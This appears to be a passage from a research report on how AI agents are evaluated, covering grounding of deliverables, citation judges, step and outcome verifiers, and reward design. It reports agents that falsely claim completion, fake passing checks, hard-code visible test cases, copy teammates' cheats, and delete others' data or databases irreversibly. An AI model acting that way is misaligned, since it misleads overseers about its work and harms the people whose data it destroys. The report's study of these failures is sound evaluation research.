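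The first half of grounding fails often in some office work. Zhou Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCowork*, tested agents on 240 tasks, divided equally among presentations, documents, spreadsheets and "cross-office" tasks that require several coordinated files. They counted a delivery failure when at least one required file was missing or empty. The rates for two models in four harnesses were:

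| Harness | Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| OpenCode | 17.1% | 55.2% |
| OpenHands | 10.4% | 56.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 24.2% | 25.0% |

The highest and lowest rates both come from OpenHands, so neither the harness nor the model alone explains them. GLM 5.3 can produce the files, since it usually did so in Claude Code. Something about how it worked with OpenCode and OpenHands kept it from delivering them, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

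An agent can score zero because one required file is missing, even if it saved the others. A cafeteria meal-planning task required five files. With a revised version of mini-SWE-agent, the agent saved four of them and reached its token limit before writing the calendar, so it scored zero. With the original version, the agent reached the same limit but had already saved all five. This suggests that agents should save a first version of every required file early, although one pair of runs can't show how often that would help.

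In six of the eight setups, wrong facts or calculations affected more tasks than missing files did. Sonnet 5, for example, turned an Nvidia financial report into slides with an editable table, but gave the gross margin as 64.0% instead of 64.6%. Checking that the file opens and the table is editable would not catch this error.

Checks for missing files can be faulty. When Zhou Liu and colleagues gave their graders an empty folder, 15 of the 60 spreadsheet graders and 7 of the 60 document graders still awarded some credit, up to a quarter of the full score. Wan and colleagues avoid this by testing each subtask's grader on an agent that does nothing, and rejecting the grader if that agent passes.

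The agent's closing message doesn't prove that the files are complete either. *FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) tested agents on 97 scientific tasks that require a set of outputs, such as a report, data tables, figures and working code. The best average score was 87.9 out of 100, but no agent fully completed more than 20.6% of the tasks. In Claude Code, 75.5% of the unsuccessful runs still ended with the agent claiming to have completed the task.

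### Findings that never reach the user

Agents can also find important information but leave it out of the valid file they deliver. EverydayBench, which Huang, Wang and colleagues released in November 2026, measures this more closely than most benchmarks. It has 77 tasks from everyday life and work, such as choosing products, planning trips and preparing research summaries.

The tasks have an average of 7.6 success criteria each. In one task, the agent recommends one to three studio flats to rent. It may choose any listings within the user's limits, but it must calculate the monthly costs correctly and quote a rent that appears on the property's own listing page.

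Programs check the arithmetic and the structure of the output. A language model then opens the pages the agent cited and judges whether they support the agent's claims. The model uses these findings to score each component of the deliverable from 1 to 5. A task passes if its weighted overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3. A task doesn't automatically fail if a citation is unreadable, because that citation may concern a minor point.

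Huang and colleagues tested 23 configurations, each a combination of model, harness and effort setting. Only 32.3% of the 1,771 runs passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both in Claude Code, shared the highest strict pass rate, 54.55% (42 of 77 tasks).

That rate depends heavily on the cutoff. Claude Opus 5.5 would pass 85.7% of the tasks with an overall cutoff of 75%, but only 11.7% with one of 95%. The ranking of configurations changes much less, at least for cutoffs between 75% and 90%. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which agents deliver more satisfactory work than of exactly how much of their work is good enough.

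To find out where agents lost points, the researchers compared four strong configurations with six cheap ones. They counted every component that scored below 5 as one deduction and sorted the deductions into three categories. *Intent* covers unstated needs that follow from the request, *research* covers finding and supporting information, and *delivery* covers putting the findings into the final files.

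| Deductions per 100 components | Strong group | Low-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: did not look into the need | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| Intent: looked into the need but did not report it | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Research | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| Delivery | 11.3 | 21.4 |

Many of these faults are small. In the strong group, 72% of the deductions were for components that scored 4. A second model sorted the deductions, and its labels matched human labels in 92 of 100 cases.

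The second row is the clearest evidence of a gap between what agents find and what they report. In one task, a user asked what three AI-related jobs pay and how fast they are growing, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, with software developers standing in for machine learning engineers. The bureau's category for developers also includes software testers and quality assurance staff, so its figures describe a broader group than the user might assume. GPT-6.1 Sol found this during its research but didn't mention it in the table or the summary.

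In ShellBench, too, agents had usually collected the information they left out. The EverydayBench count is somewhat broader because it also includes points that the agent put in a file but worded too weakly or placed where the user was unlikely to notice them.

The strong configurations looked into more of the user's unstated needs, but they left out findings about as often as the cheap ones. They may still have reported a larger share of what they found, because an agent that finds more has more to leave out.

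About two thirds of the strong group's research deductions were for claims the cited page didn't support. The most common fault was adding detail to a claim that was basically sound. When a bookstore asked for sourced ways to grow its newsletter, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed a referral scheme with rewards ranging from a public mention to store credit, but the cited page supported only the public mention. Weaker configurations more often contradicted their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna, in the Pi harness, placed a 2027 conference in Nashville, although the page it cited listed Seattle.

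By contrast, the strong group failed to produce a valid output file in only 0.3% of runs, compared with 7.1% for the low-cost group. On these tasks, the best agents have nearly solved the first half of grounding but not the second. EvoCowork found higher rates of missing files, but it tested different models and many of its tasks require several files, so its results don't contradict this.

### How well a model can check citations

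The EverydayBench results depend on a model's ability to tell whether a page supports a claim. Huang and colleagues tested this by deliberately introducing 472 faults into agents' outputs:

| Fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Citation replaced with a page from another site | 97.4% |
| Name of a person, product or other entity changed | 90.8% |
| Citation replaced with another page from the same site | 88.9% |
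| Value, such as a price, changed | 85.8% |
| All faults | 90.7% |

A simpler judge, which gave the whole output one score without checking each claim against its page, caught 80.7%. So checking individual claims helped, especially with altered values and names.

The full judge also wrongly flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims (11.7%). Suppose a report contains 100 claims, of which 10 are false. At these rates, the judge would flag about 9 of the false claims and 10 or 11 of the true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. It could still save a reviewer a lot of time, but an agent that deleted every flagged claim would remove more true claims than false ones.

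Support for a claim can also disappear after the agent has finished. When the researchers graded the same outputs again 30 days later, the average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% because prices, availability and other details on the cited pages had changed. Saving a dated copy of each cited page would let a later reader tell an outdated claim from one that was never supported.

### How much the harness matters

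GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate on EverydayBench was 12.99% in the Qwen Code harness, 20.78% in Pi, 22.08% in Goose and 32.47% in Codex. Huang and colleagues conclude that the harness matters substantially, partly because it affects how well an agent can reconcile evidence and turn it into a valid deliverable.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the harness, however, because Codex ran at high effort and the other three ran at medium effort. In Codex, raising the effort alone from medium to high increased GPT-6 Sol's pass rate from 28.57% to 38.96%. With the same model at medium effort, Qwen Code passed 32.47% of tasks, slightly more than Codex.

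With GPT-5.6 Luna, the three harnesses that ran at medium effort still differed by about nine percentage points, or seven tasks. Each configuration ran each task only once, so some of that difference could be due to chance. The harness probably affects delivery, as the EvoCowork results also suggest, but the range from 12.99% to 32.47% can't be attributed to it alone.

### Answers that go beyond the evidence

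EverydayBench checks whether a cited page supports a claim, but not whether the agent saw the supporting text before writing the claim. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested the second question with agents that operate a web browser by looking at screenshots and clicking.

When asked what the medical site WebMD says about burnout, one agent answered that WebMD recognises it as a real condition and offers advice on managing it. The answer was plausible but unsupported, because the only relevant page the agent had reached was a list of search results with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout".

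The benchmark has 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people listed the evidence an agent needs to see. For example, if a user wants compact furniture for occasional guests, the agent has to see that the item can serve as a bed and that its dimensions suit a small room. The agent can choose any item and take any route through the site.

Nam and colleagues assign three values to each run. The value *s* is 1 if the answer appears to complete the task, *e* is 1 if the agent saw the required evidence, and *g* is 1 if that evidence supports the answer's main claims. Otherwise each value is 0. The apparent success rate is the average of *s*, and the rate of supported success is the average of

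*s* × *e* × *g*.

Combining the English and Korean results gives these rates for the three commercial agents:

| Agent | Appears successful | Also saw the required evidence | Also supported its main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 83.2% | 70.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude | 75.9% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| GPT | 60.9% | 49.5% | 35.0% |

Gemini's gap of about 35 points has two parts. In 12.7% of runs, the agent gave a plausible answer without seeing the required evidence, a failure that calls for more research. In another 21.8%, it saw the evidence but made claims that went beyond it, which calls for more careful writing. The ranking also depends on whether answers must be supported, since Claude appeared successful more often than GPT but supported its answers slightly less often.

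An unsupported answer can still be true. The WebMD answer might happen to match information elsewhere on the site. The gap therefore shows how often a user would have to check an answer that looked finished, not how often the answer was wrong.

The evidence standard is also strict, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that it may give too little credit to answers that combine evidence with common sense. In one disputed case, a human accepted an answer based on search results, but the main judge required the agent to open the city's own alerts page. The judge agreed with human labels on 91.3% of 126 runs. Three people reviewed 27 of the Gemini runs that the judge had marked as lacking required evidence, and all three agreed in 25 of them.

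Claims that go beyond the evidence are common in longer reports too. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found clear overclaiming in 78.1% of 800 runs in which eight models attempted research tasks.

### A sourced answer to the wrong question

Grounding can reveal a missing file, an invented fact or an unsupported conclusion, but not whether the deliverable answers the right question.

One EverydayBench user wanted a quick check of the market before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays. The city restricts short-term rentals of whole homes that the owner doesn't live in, so the plan could fail even if the market was excellent. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but didn't check the local rules. A user who relied on such a report could still buy a cabin that they can't legally rent out, even if every revenue figure in it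 was perfectly sourced.

Similarly, the invoice memo could list every unpaid invoice with the correct amount, date and source, but not help an owner who needed to know which suppliers had threatened to stop deliveries. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the memo with its purpose as well as its evidence.

A source can also be wrong, so agreement among files that copy from it doesn't show that they are correct. Yumou Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in *DeliverBench* on 11 long professional projects, such as audits and contract drafting. They warn that files can agree perfectly because they all repeat the same unsupported value.

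Their scores also separate complete files from usable ones. The agents averaged 75.8 out of 100 for completeness but only 54.4 for usability. In a forensic investigation, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 for agreement between files but 60 for whether the whole package met the recipient's needs. Among other problems, the package didn't make clear enough which authorisations were still outstanding or in what order to review and issue the findings.

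### Whether grounding helps agents finish

Most of this evidence shows that grounding improves measurement. APIFlow-Bench, EverydayBench and EVIDENT check runs after they end, so the agents can't fix what the checks find. EVIDENT's evidence requirements lowered Gemini's success rate from 83.2% to 48.6% without changing any of its answers. The lower rate gives users a better idea of what they can rely on, but it doesn't show that an agent would complete more tasks if it had to meet those requirements.

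Some direct evidence suggests that checking for missing outputs can rescue a task. In OneDayAgent, the final check found that a slide deck was missing, and the agent created it. In DeliverBench's forensic project, Claude Opus 5 detected that it had never submitted a required workbook. It rebuilt the file with 3,327 transactions, which later parts of the analysis needed, and got the highest final score on that project. These cases don't show how much such repairs raise completion on average.

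EvoCowork comes closer to a controlled test. Two automated methods revised the mini-SWE-agent harness, using feedback from tasks that involved one type of file, while the model stayed the same. Zhou Liu and colleagues then compared the original and revised harnesses on 120 new tasks:

| | Original | First method (ACE) | Second method (AHE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with missing or empty files | 26.7% | 21.7% | 18.3% |
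| Tasks with wrong facts or calculations | 50.8% | 54.2% | 55.8% |
| Score on single-type tasks | 45.8 | 50.7 | 48.5 |
| Score on cross-office tasks | 28.7 | 28.7 | 27.0 |

Both revised harnesses delivered more complete sets of files and scored higher on single-type tasks, but neither improved cross-office work. Factual errors became more common, partly because the grader had more files to inspect. The second method added a completion check that crashed in 31 of the 120 runs, so a badly built check can prevent delivery. Each method produced only one revised harness. The scores include partial credit, so they don't show how many more tasks the agents fully completed.

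None of these studies changed only the second half of grounding and measured the effect on completion. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of agents the same tasks and requiring only one group to attach evidence to each claim and correct anything unsupported before delivery. An independent grader would need to score completeness as well as support, because otherwise an agent could raise its score by deleting unsupported claims.

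## What outside checks catch and miss

When an agent misjudges its own work, a verifier may still catch the problem. The verifier can be a program that runs tests, a person who reviews the files or a second language model. A step verifier reads the run and marks each step as right or wrong, while a result verifier judges only the finished work. Researchers often call these process and outcome reward models. In the invoice task, a step verifier could catch a misread amount as the agent enters it in the ledger, and a result verifier could catch a missing memo.

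Developers use verifiers to choose the best of several attempts, to correct a run in progress, and to provide the reward in training. Choosing among attempts is the least demanding use, since the verifier only has to rank a good attempt above a bad one. To correct a run, it has to detect mistakes soon after they happen without often interrupting sound work. Training is the most demanding use because the agent gets better at whatever earns the reward, so a loophole it finds in one run in a hundred can become its usual method.

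### Finding the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues tested how well models judge steps. They built a benchmark called Traverse from 1,423 runs in which people had marked the first mistake, if there was one. Six leading models read each complete run and tried to name the step with the first mistake. The table shows how often they were right on the runs that contained a mistake.

| Judge | Software: exact step | Software: within three steps | Terminal: exact step | Terminal: within three steps |
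|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

No judge found the exact step in even a third of these runs. The judges did better on the biology analyses, where the best score was 63.2%, but flawed runs there average only 12 steps, compared with 28 in software and 35 in the terminal.

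Claude Opus 4.6 scored so low on software mainly because it flagged only 31.7% of the flawed software runs, and it couldn't identify the faulty step in a run it hadn't flagged. Among the flawed runs it did flag, it identified the faulty step about 23% of the time, not far below GPT-5.5's 27%.

When a judge names a step close to the mistake but not the exact one, it still helps a developer who is debugging the run by hand, because it narrows the search to a few steps. It is less useful to a harness that automatically returns the run to the point before the mistake. If the judge is off by two steps, the harness may keep the mistake or discard good work. Some of these near misses may also be defensible, since the human annotators didn't always agree on the step.

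These scores probably overstate how well the same models could correct a run in progress. The judges had access to how each run ended, but a verifier checking a live run has to assess each step before its consequences appear. False alarms can also outnumber true ones when errors are rare. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues used for training, 4.3% of steps were wrong. At that rate, a verifier that caught 80% of the wrong steps and flagged 5% of the correct ones would raise about 34 true alarms and 48 false ones in every 1,000 steps.

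### Filtering finished runs

Each judge's answer also shows whether it flagged a mistake in the run, so a user could keep only the unflagged runs. Traverse has 306 software runs with a mistake, which the paper calls failed, and 294 without one, which it calls correct. A user who picked one of these runs at random would get a correct one 49% of the time.

GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of the failed runs, or 251 of them. Only 60.9% of the runs it flagged had failed, so it must have flagged about 412 in all, including 161 correct ones. That leaves 133 correct runs and 55 failed ones without a flag, and the share of correct runs rises to

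133 / (133 + 55) ≈ 71%.

The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a much smaller improvement:

| Runs kept | Correct | Failed | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 294 | 306 | 49% |
| Runs GPT-5.5 doesn't flag | 133 | 55 | 71% |
| Runs Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't flag | 244 | 209 | 54% |

GPT-5.5's filter discards more than half of the correct runs. That may be acceptable if a run costs a few cents and the agent can easily produce more, but it makes little sense if each run takes hours of computing.

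The paper's own summary of these results is more favourable than it should be. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that failed) with recall (the share of failed runs that the judge flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best F1 was 69.9% for software runs and 88.2% for terminal runs, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges detect terminal failures far more reliably. But 75% of the terminal runs in Traverse had failed, compared with 51% of the software runs. A judge that flagged every run as failed without reading it would score about 86% on terminal runs and 67.5% on software runs, and that software score is higher than those of five of the six models. GPT-5.5 came close to doing this on terminal runs, where it flagged about 80% of the correct runs as failed.

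"Correct" here also refers only to the absence of a mistake, because the benchmark scores judges on whether a run contains one. In the larger collection of runs, annotators could not find a first mistake in 43% of the failures. If Traverse includes runs like these among its correct ones, some of the 133 that pass GPT-5.5's filter may not have completed their task.

### How Scout learns to judge steps

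Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a small verifier with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Qwen 3.5-397B, one of the judges it competes with, is roughly a hundred times larger.

People had labelled each step only as right or wrong, so the researchers needed explanations for Scout to learn from. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and had it explain why each step was right or wrong. They kept an explanation only if its verdicts matched every label. They first trained Scout to imitate explanations of 1,904 runs, then used reinforcement learning. In this second stage, Scout wrote four analyses of each run, and the training made it more likely to produce analyses like those that scored above the average of the four.

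The scoring rule has to deal with the fact that about 91% of the steps are correct, which makes approving everything a tempting strategy. Let *R*₍c₎ be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and *R*₍i₎ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a run of 30 steps with three mistakes, averaging the two shares and multiplying them give very different incentives:

| Scout's labels | Average of the two | Product |
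|---|---|---|
| Approves all 30 steps | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flags all 30 steps | 0.50 | 0 |
| Catches two mistakes and wrongly flags three correct steps | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The average would give Scout half marks for approving everything, while the product gives it zero. Rewarding only a perfect set of labels would also give Scout nothing for approving everything, but even the useful analysis in the last row would score zero, and Scout would rarely get any signal to learn from.

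The product can leave Scout without a signal too. If none of the four analyses catches a mistake, they all score zero and training has no reason to prefer one over another. The researchers therefore gave some credit for correctly saying whether the run contains a mistake at all. For a run that does, the full reward is

*r* = 0.7 × *R*₍c₎ × *R*₍i₎ + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0).

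When a run has no incorrect steps, *R*₍i₎ is undefined, and Scout gets the full reward if it approves every step and nothing if it flags even one. This should strongly discourage false alarms.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located mistakes better than the much larger models on 258 runs that it hadn't seen in training. They also report that it could locate mistakes in the biology analyses, although it had trained only on software and terminal runs.

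### Choosing the best of several attempts

To test whether Scout helps agents complete more tasks, the researchers had it score several finished attempts at each task and kept the one it rated most likely to be correct. The agents received no further training.

| Benchmark | Success with one attempt | Success with Scout's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 78.0% |
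| BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The terminal result is impressive for such a small model, though the gain amounts to only seven or eight of 89 tasks. Using a larger model to choose doesn't guarantee a gain. Gemini 3 Flash's choices succeeded on 80.9% of the same tasks, slightly below the single-attempt rate.

The size of the software gain depends on which model is the baseline. The 75.6% is Claude Opus 4.6's rate, but Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% with one attempt, and using that rate would halve the gain to 1.2 points. Scout's training runs also came from versions of the same software and terminal benchmarks, so it may have seen other attempts at some of the tasks. BixBench avoids this overlap, and the gain there was 3.1 points.

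Rahman and colleagues used Scout as a result verifier, ranking the attempts by a single probability that the whole run was correct. The improvement therefore may not come from Scout's skill at finding mistakes. Its training on steps may well have helped, but to show that, they would need to compare it with a similar model trained only on outcomes.

No verifier can choose a good attempt if the invoice agent forgets the memo every time.

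### Damage in runs that pass

A result verifier can accept a run in which the agent did serious harm. Rahman and colleagues audited their runs for unsafe actions, such as the earlier example of deleting an experiment to free disk space, and found 65. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). According to the model that judged them, none of the actions was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged the risk in only 3% of cases.

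Of the roughly 1,150 runs scored as solved, one model judged that 3 contained an irreversible, destructive action, and another judged that 14 did (about 0.3% and 1.2%). Even at the lower rate, a firm whose agents solved 1,000 tasks a day could expect about three such incidents a day if its runs resembled these.

The step labels missed many of the same actions. Annotators marked 54% of the unsafe steps correct. Their definition counted a step as a mistake only if it led away from a solution, and an agent that deletes someone else's data may still be moving towards its own goal. A simple search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions. To catch most of them, a verifier has to read the whole run and check for harm as well as progress.

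The audit also found agents that faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended scientific tasks, where no automatic test could detect it.

### Agents fitted to the visible cases

An agent can also produce work that passes a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having coding agents build other agents. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent must build an agent from scratch, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In another ten, it must add features to an existing agent, and in the remaining five, it must raise a benchmark score.

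For the first two groups, the coding agent gets a full written requirement and two example cases. It can submit its work repeatedly and see its scores on those two cases. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six hidden cases, which test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out.

Eleven of the agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One of them had the two visible cases written into its code.

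These numbers don't measure overfitting alone, since the hidden cases cover more of the requirement. The benchmark-improvement tasks give a fairer comparison because their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. On those tasks, the coding agents' changes raised scores by 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones. Some of that difference would be expected even without deliberate fitting, because the researchers selected the version with the best visible score, and luck contributes to the best score.

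In other cases, the overfitting was obvious from the code. On a benchmark called PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an agent that looked for keywords in each task and followed ready-made instructions for the categories it had seen. This raised the score on visible cases by 59.4 points but lowered it by 15.1 points on hidden ones.

Reviewing the code was a poor way to tell which of the agents built from scratch would work. A model reviewed all 50. Excluding agents by the weakest builder, the average code score was 44.2 for those that scored zero on the hidden cases and 45.8 for the rest. Running the agents revealed faults that the code review missed. Of the hidden-case executions that the researchers traced, 58.1% failed basic validity checks, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

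Visible cases still help. Wang and colleagues repeated two tasks with different numbers of visible examples. When the coding agent got two examples instead of none, its average hidden-case score rose from 0.0 to 34.3 on one task and from 4.2 to 33.5 on the other. Four examples brought no further improvement. Each average covers only three builds, and results varied widely between builds, but the pattern suggests that a few examples help an agent understand the job and that a separate hidden set is needed to check whether it has understood.

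### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking occurs when an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. It is difficult to measure because neither human inspection nor judgement by another model is fully reliable, as Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Efroni therefore plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table combines the tracker's rates with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

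| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates vary so widely that a general statement about how much "AI agents" cheat would be nearly meaningless. The lowest rates show that an agent can be capable without cheating often, at least in these scenarios. But the scenarios may not resemble a particular user's work, and outsiders can't easily examine the test items because Gray Swan keeps them private so that they stay out of training data.

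The rates also don't measure how often a bad result would get past a check, because Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with the scorer. Faisal describes an example in which an agent had to free space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This run would pass a check of free disk space but fail a check that the other team's file still existed.

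What an agent knows about how its work will be accepted can affect how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop cheating from spreading to other agents either. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A harness for teams of agents should therefore probably keep rejected cheats out of the record that other agents read, rather than just label them as rejected.

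### Code that passes tests but not review

Even an honest agent whose code passes every test may not have produced something people want to use. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch, the maintainers decided whether to accept it into the project.

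Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by tests. Some rejections concerned style or project conventions, but others were for patches that broke other code or didn't solve the original problem.

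This is good evidence that a change can pass tests without being acceptable, but it doesn't show that the agents were incapable of producing an acceptable one. They had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. More recent models may do better, perhaps by writing better code, since METR found that the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

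Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI notes that tests from real software projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. METR found little of this in its sample, where only one of 27 issues had a patch that failed the tests but that maintainers accepted.

### Rewarding steps or rewarding outcomes

Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback in mathematics. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school-level word problems. Rewarding outcomes and rewarding steps gave similar rates of correct final answers, but feedback on steps led to fewer errors in the reasoning behind those answers. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems and found a clearer advantage for feedback on steps. A verifier trained on step labels picked a correct solution for about 78% of problems,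 compared with 72% for one trained on outcomes. The team used these verifiers only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

These results may not carry over to agents. An agent's doubtful edit may be harmless or easy to reverse, whereas a wrong line in a proof stays wrong whatever comes later. An agent can also forget a separate part of its task, such as writing a memo, and a finished proof has no such part.

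Many researchers nevertheless expect step rewards to help. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models and called for training with detailed feedback on each step. Rahman and colleagues likewise suggest using a verifier such as Scout to reward agents during training. Failure analysis can identify a skill that agents lack, but finding out whether step rewards would teach it requires a training experiment. Scout's results come from choosing among finished runs, which is a much less demanding test of a verifier than training an agent to score well on it.

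The main argument for step rewards is that an outcome reward contains very little information. A run of 200 steps gets a single pass or fail. If the invoice agent gets every figure right but omits the memo, its 40 correct readings earn no more than 40 wrong ones would. When every attempt at a hard task fails, all of them earn zero, so the agent learns nothing from comparing them. Outcome rewards can also reinforce mistakes, because they reward every step in a successful run. About 30% of the solved runs that Rahman and colleagues collected contained a mistake.

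Giving an agent a point for every step that a verifier approves creates a different problem, because the agent can earn more by rereading invoices until it reaches the step limit than by finishing in 60 steps. Averaging the points removes the advantage of longer runs, but a run with no mistakes still gets full marks even if the agent never writes the memo. Labels like those used to train Scout would be especially easy to exploit in this way, because looking at something is never labeled a mistake.

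One remedy is to reward progress. Let Φ(*s*) be the share of the task's requirements met in state *s*, and reward each step by how much it changes that share. Over a run of *T* steps, the intermediate values cancel out:

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*ₜ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀), where *t* = *T*.

The agent now gets no reward for rereading an invoice, and it loses as much for breaking something as it gains for fixing it. But the total reward is only a partial score for the final state, so the agent could still get nearly all of it without writing the memo. A large bonus for completing the whole task would make the last requirement matter more, but the bonus would depend on an outcome check, and the agent would have a reason to look for ways around that check.

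How strong that reason is depends on how hard the task is. Imagine that an honest attempt passes the tests 20% of the time, while writing the expected answers straight into the code passes 90% of the time. Outcome rewards will then favour the shortcut. If a second check catches a share *d* of the shortcuts and gives them zero, honest work earns more on average only when

0.9 × (1 − *d*) < 0.2,

which means that the check has to catch more than 78% of them. For an agent that passes honestly 80% of the time, catching just over 11% would be enough. Training on tasks that are far beyond an agent's ability therefore demands a much better verifier than training on tasks it can nearly do.

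Learning to cheat in training may affect a model's behaviour beyond the training tasks. InternetUA reports that in Anthropic research from August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. In Vaid's experiments, which involved no training, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a new one, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.
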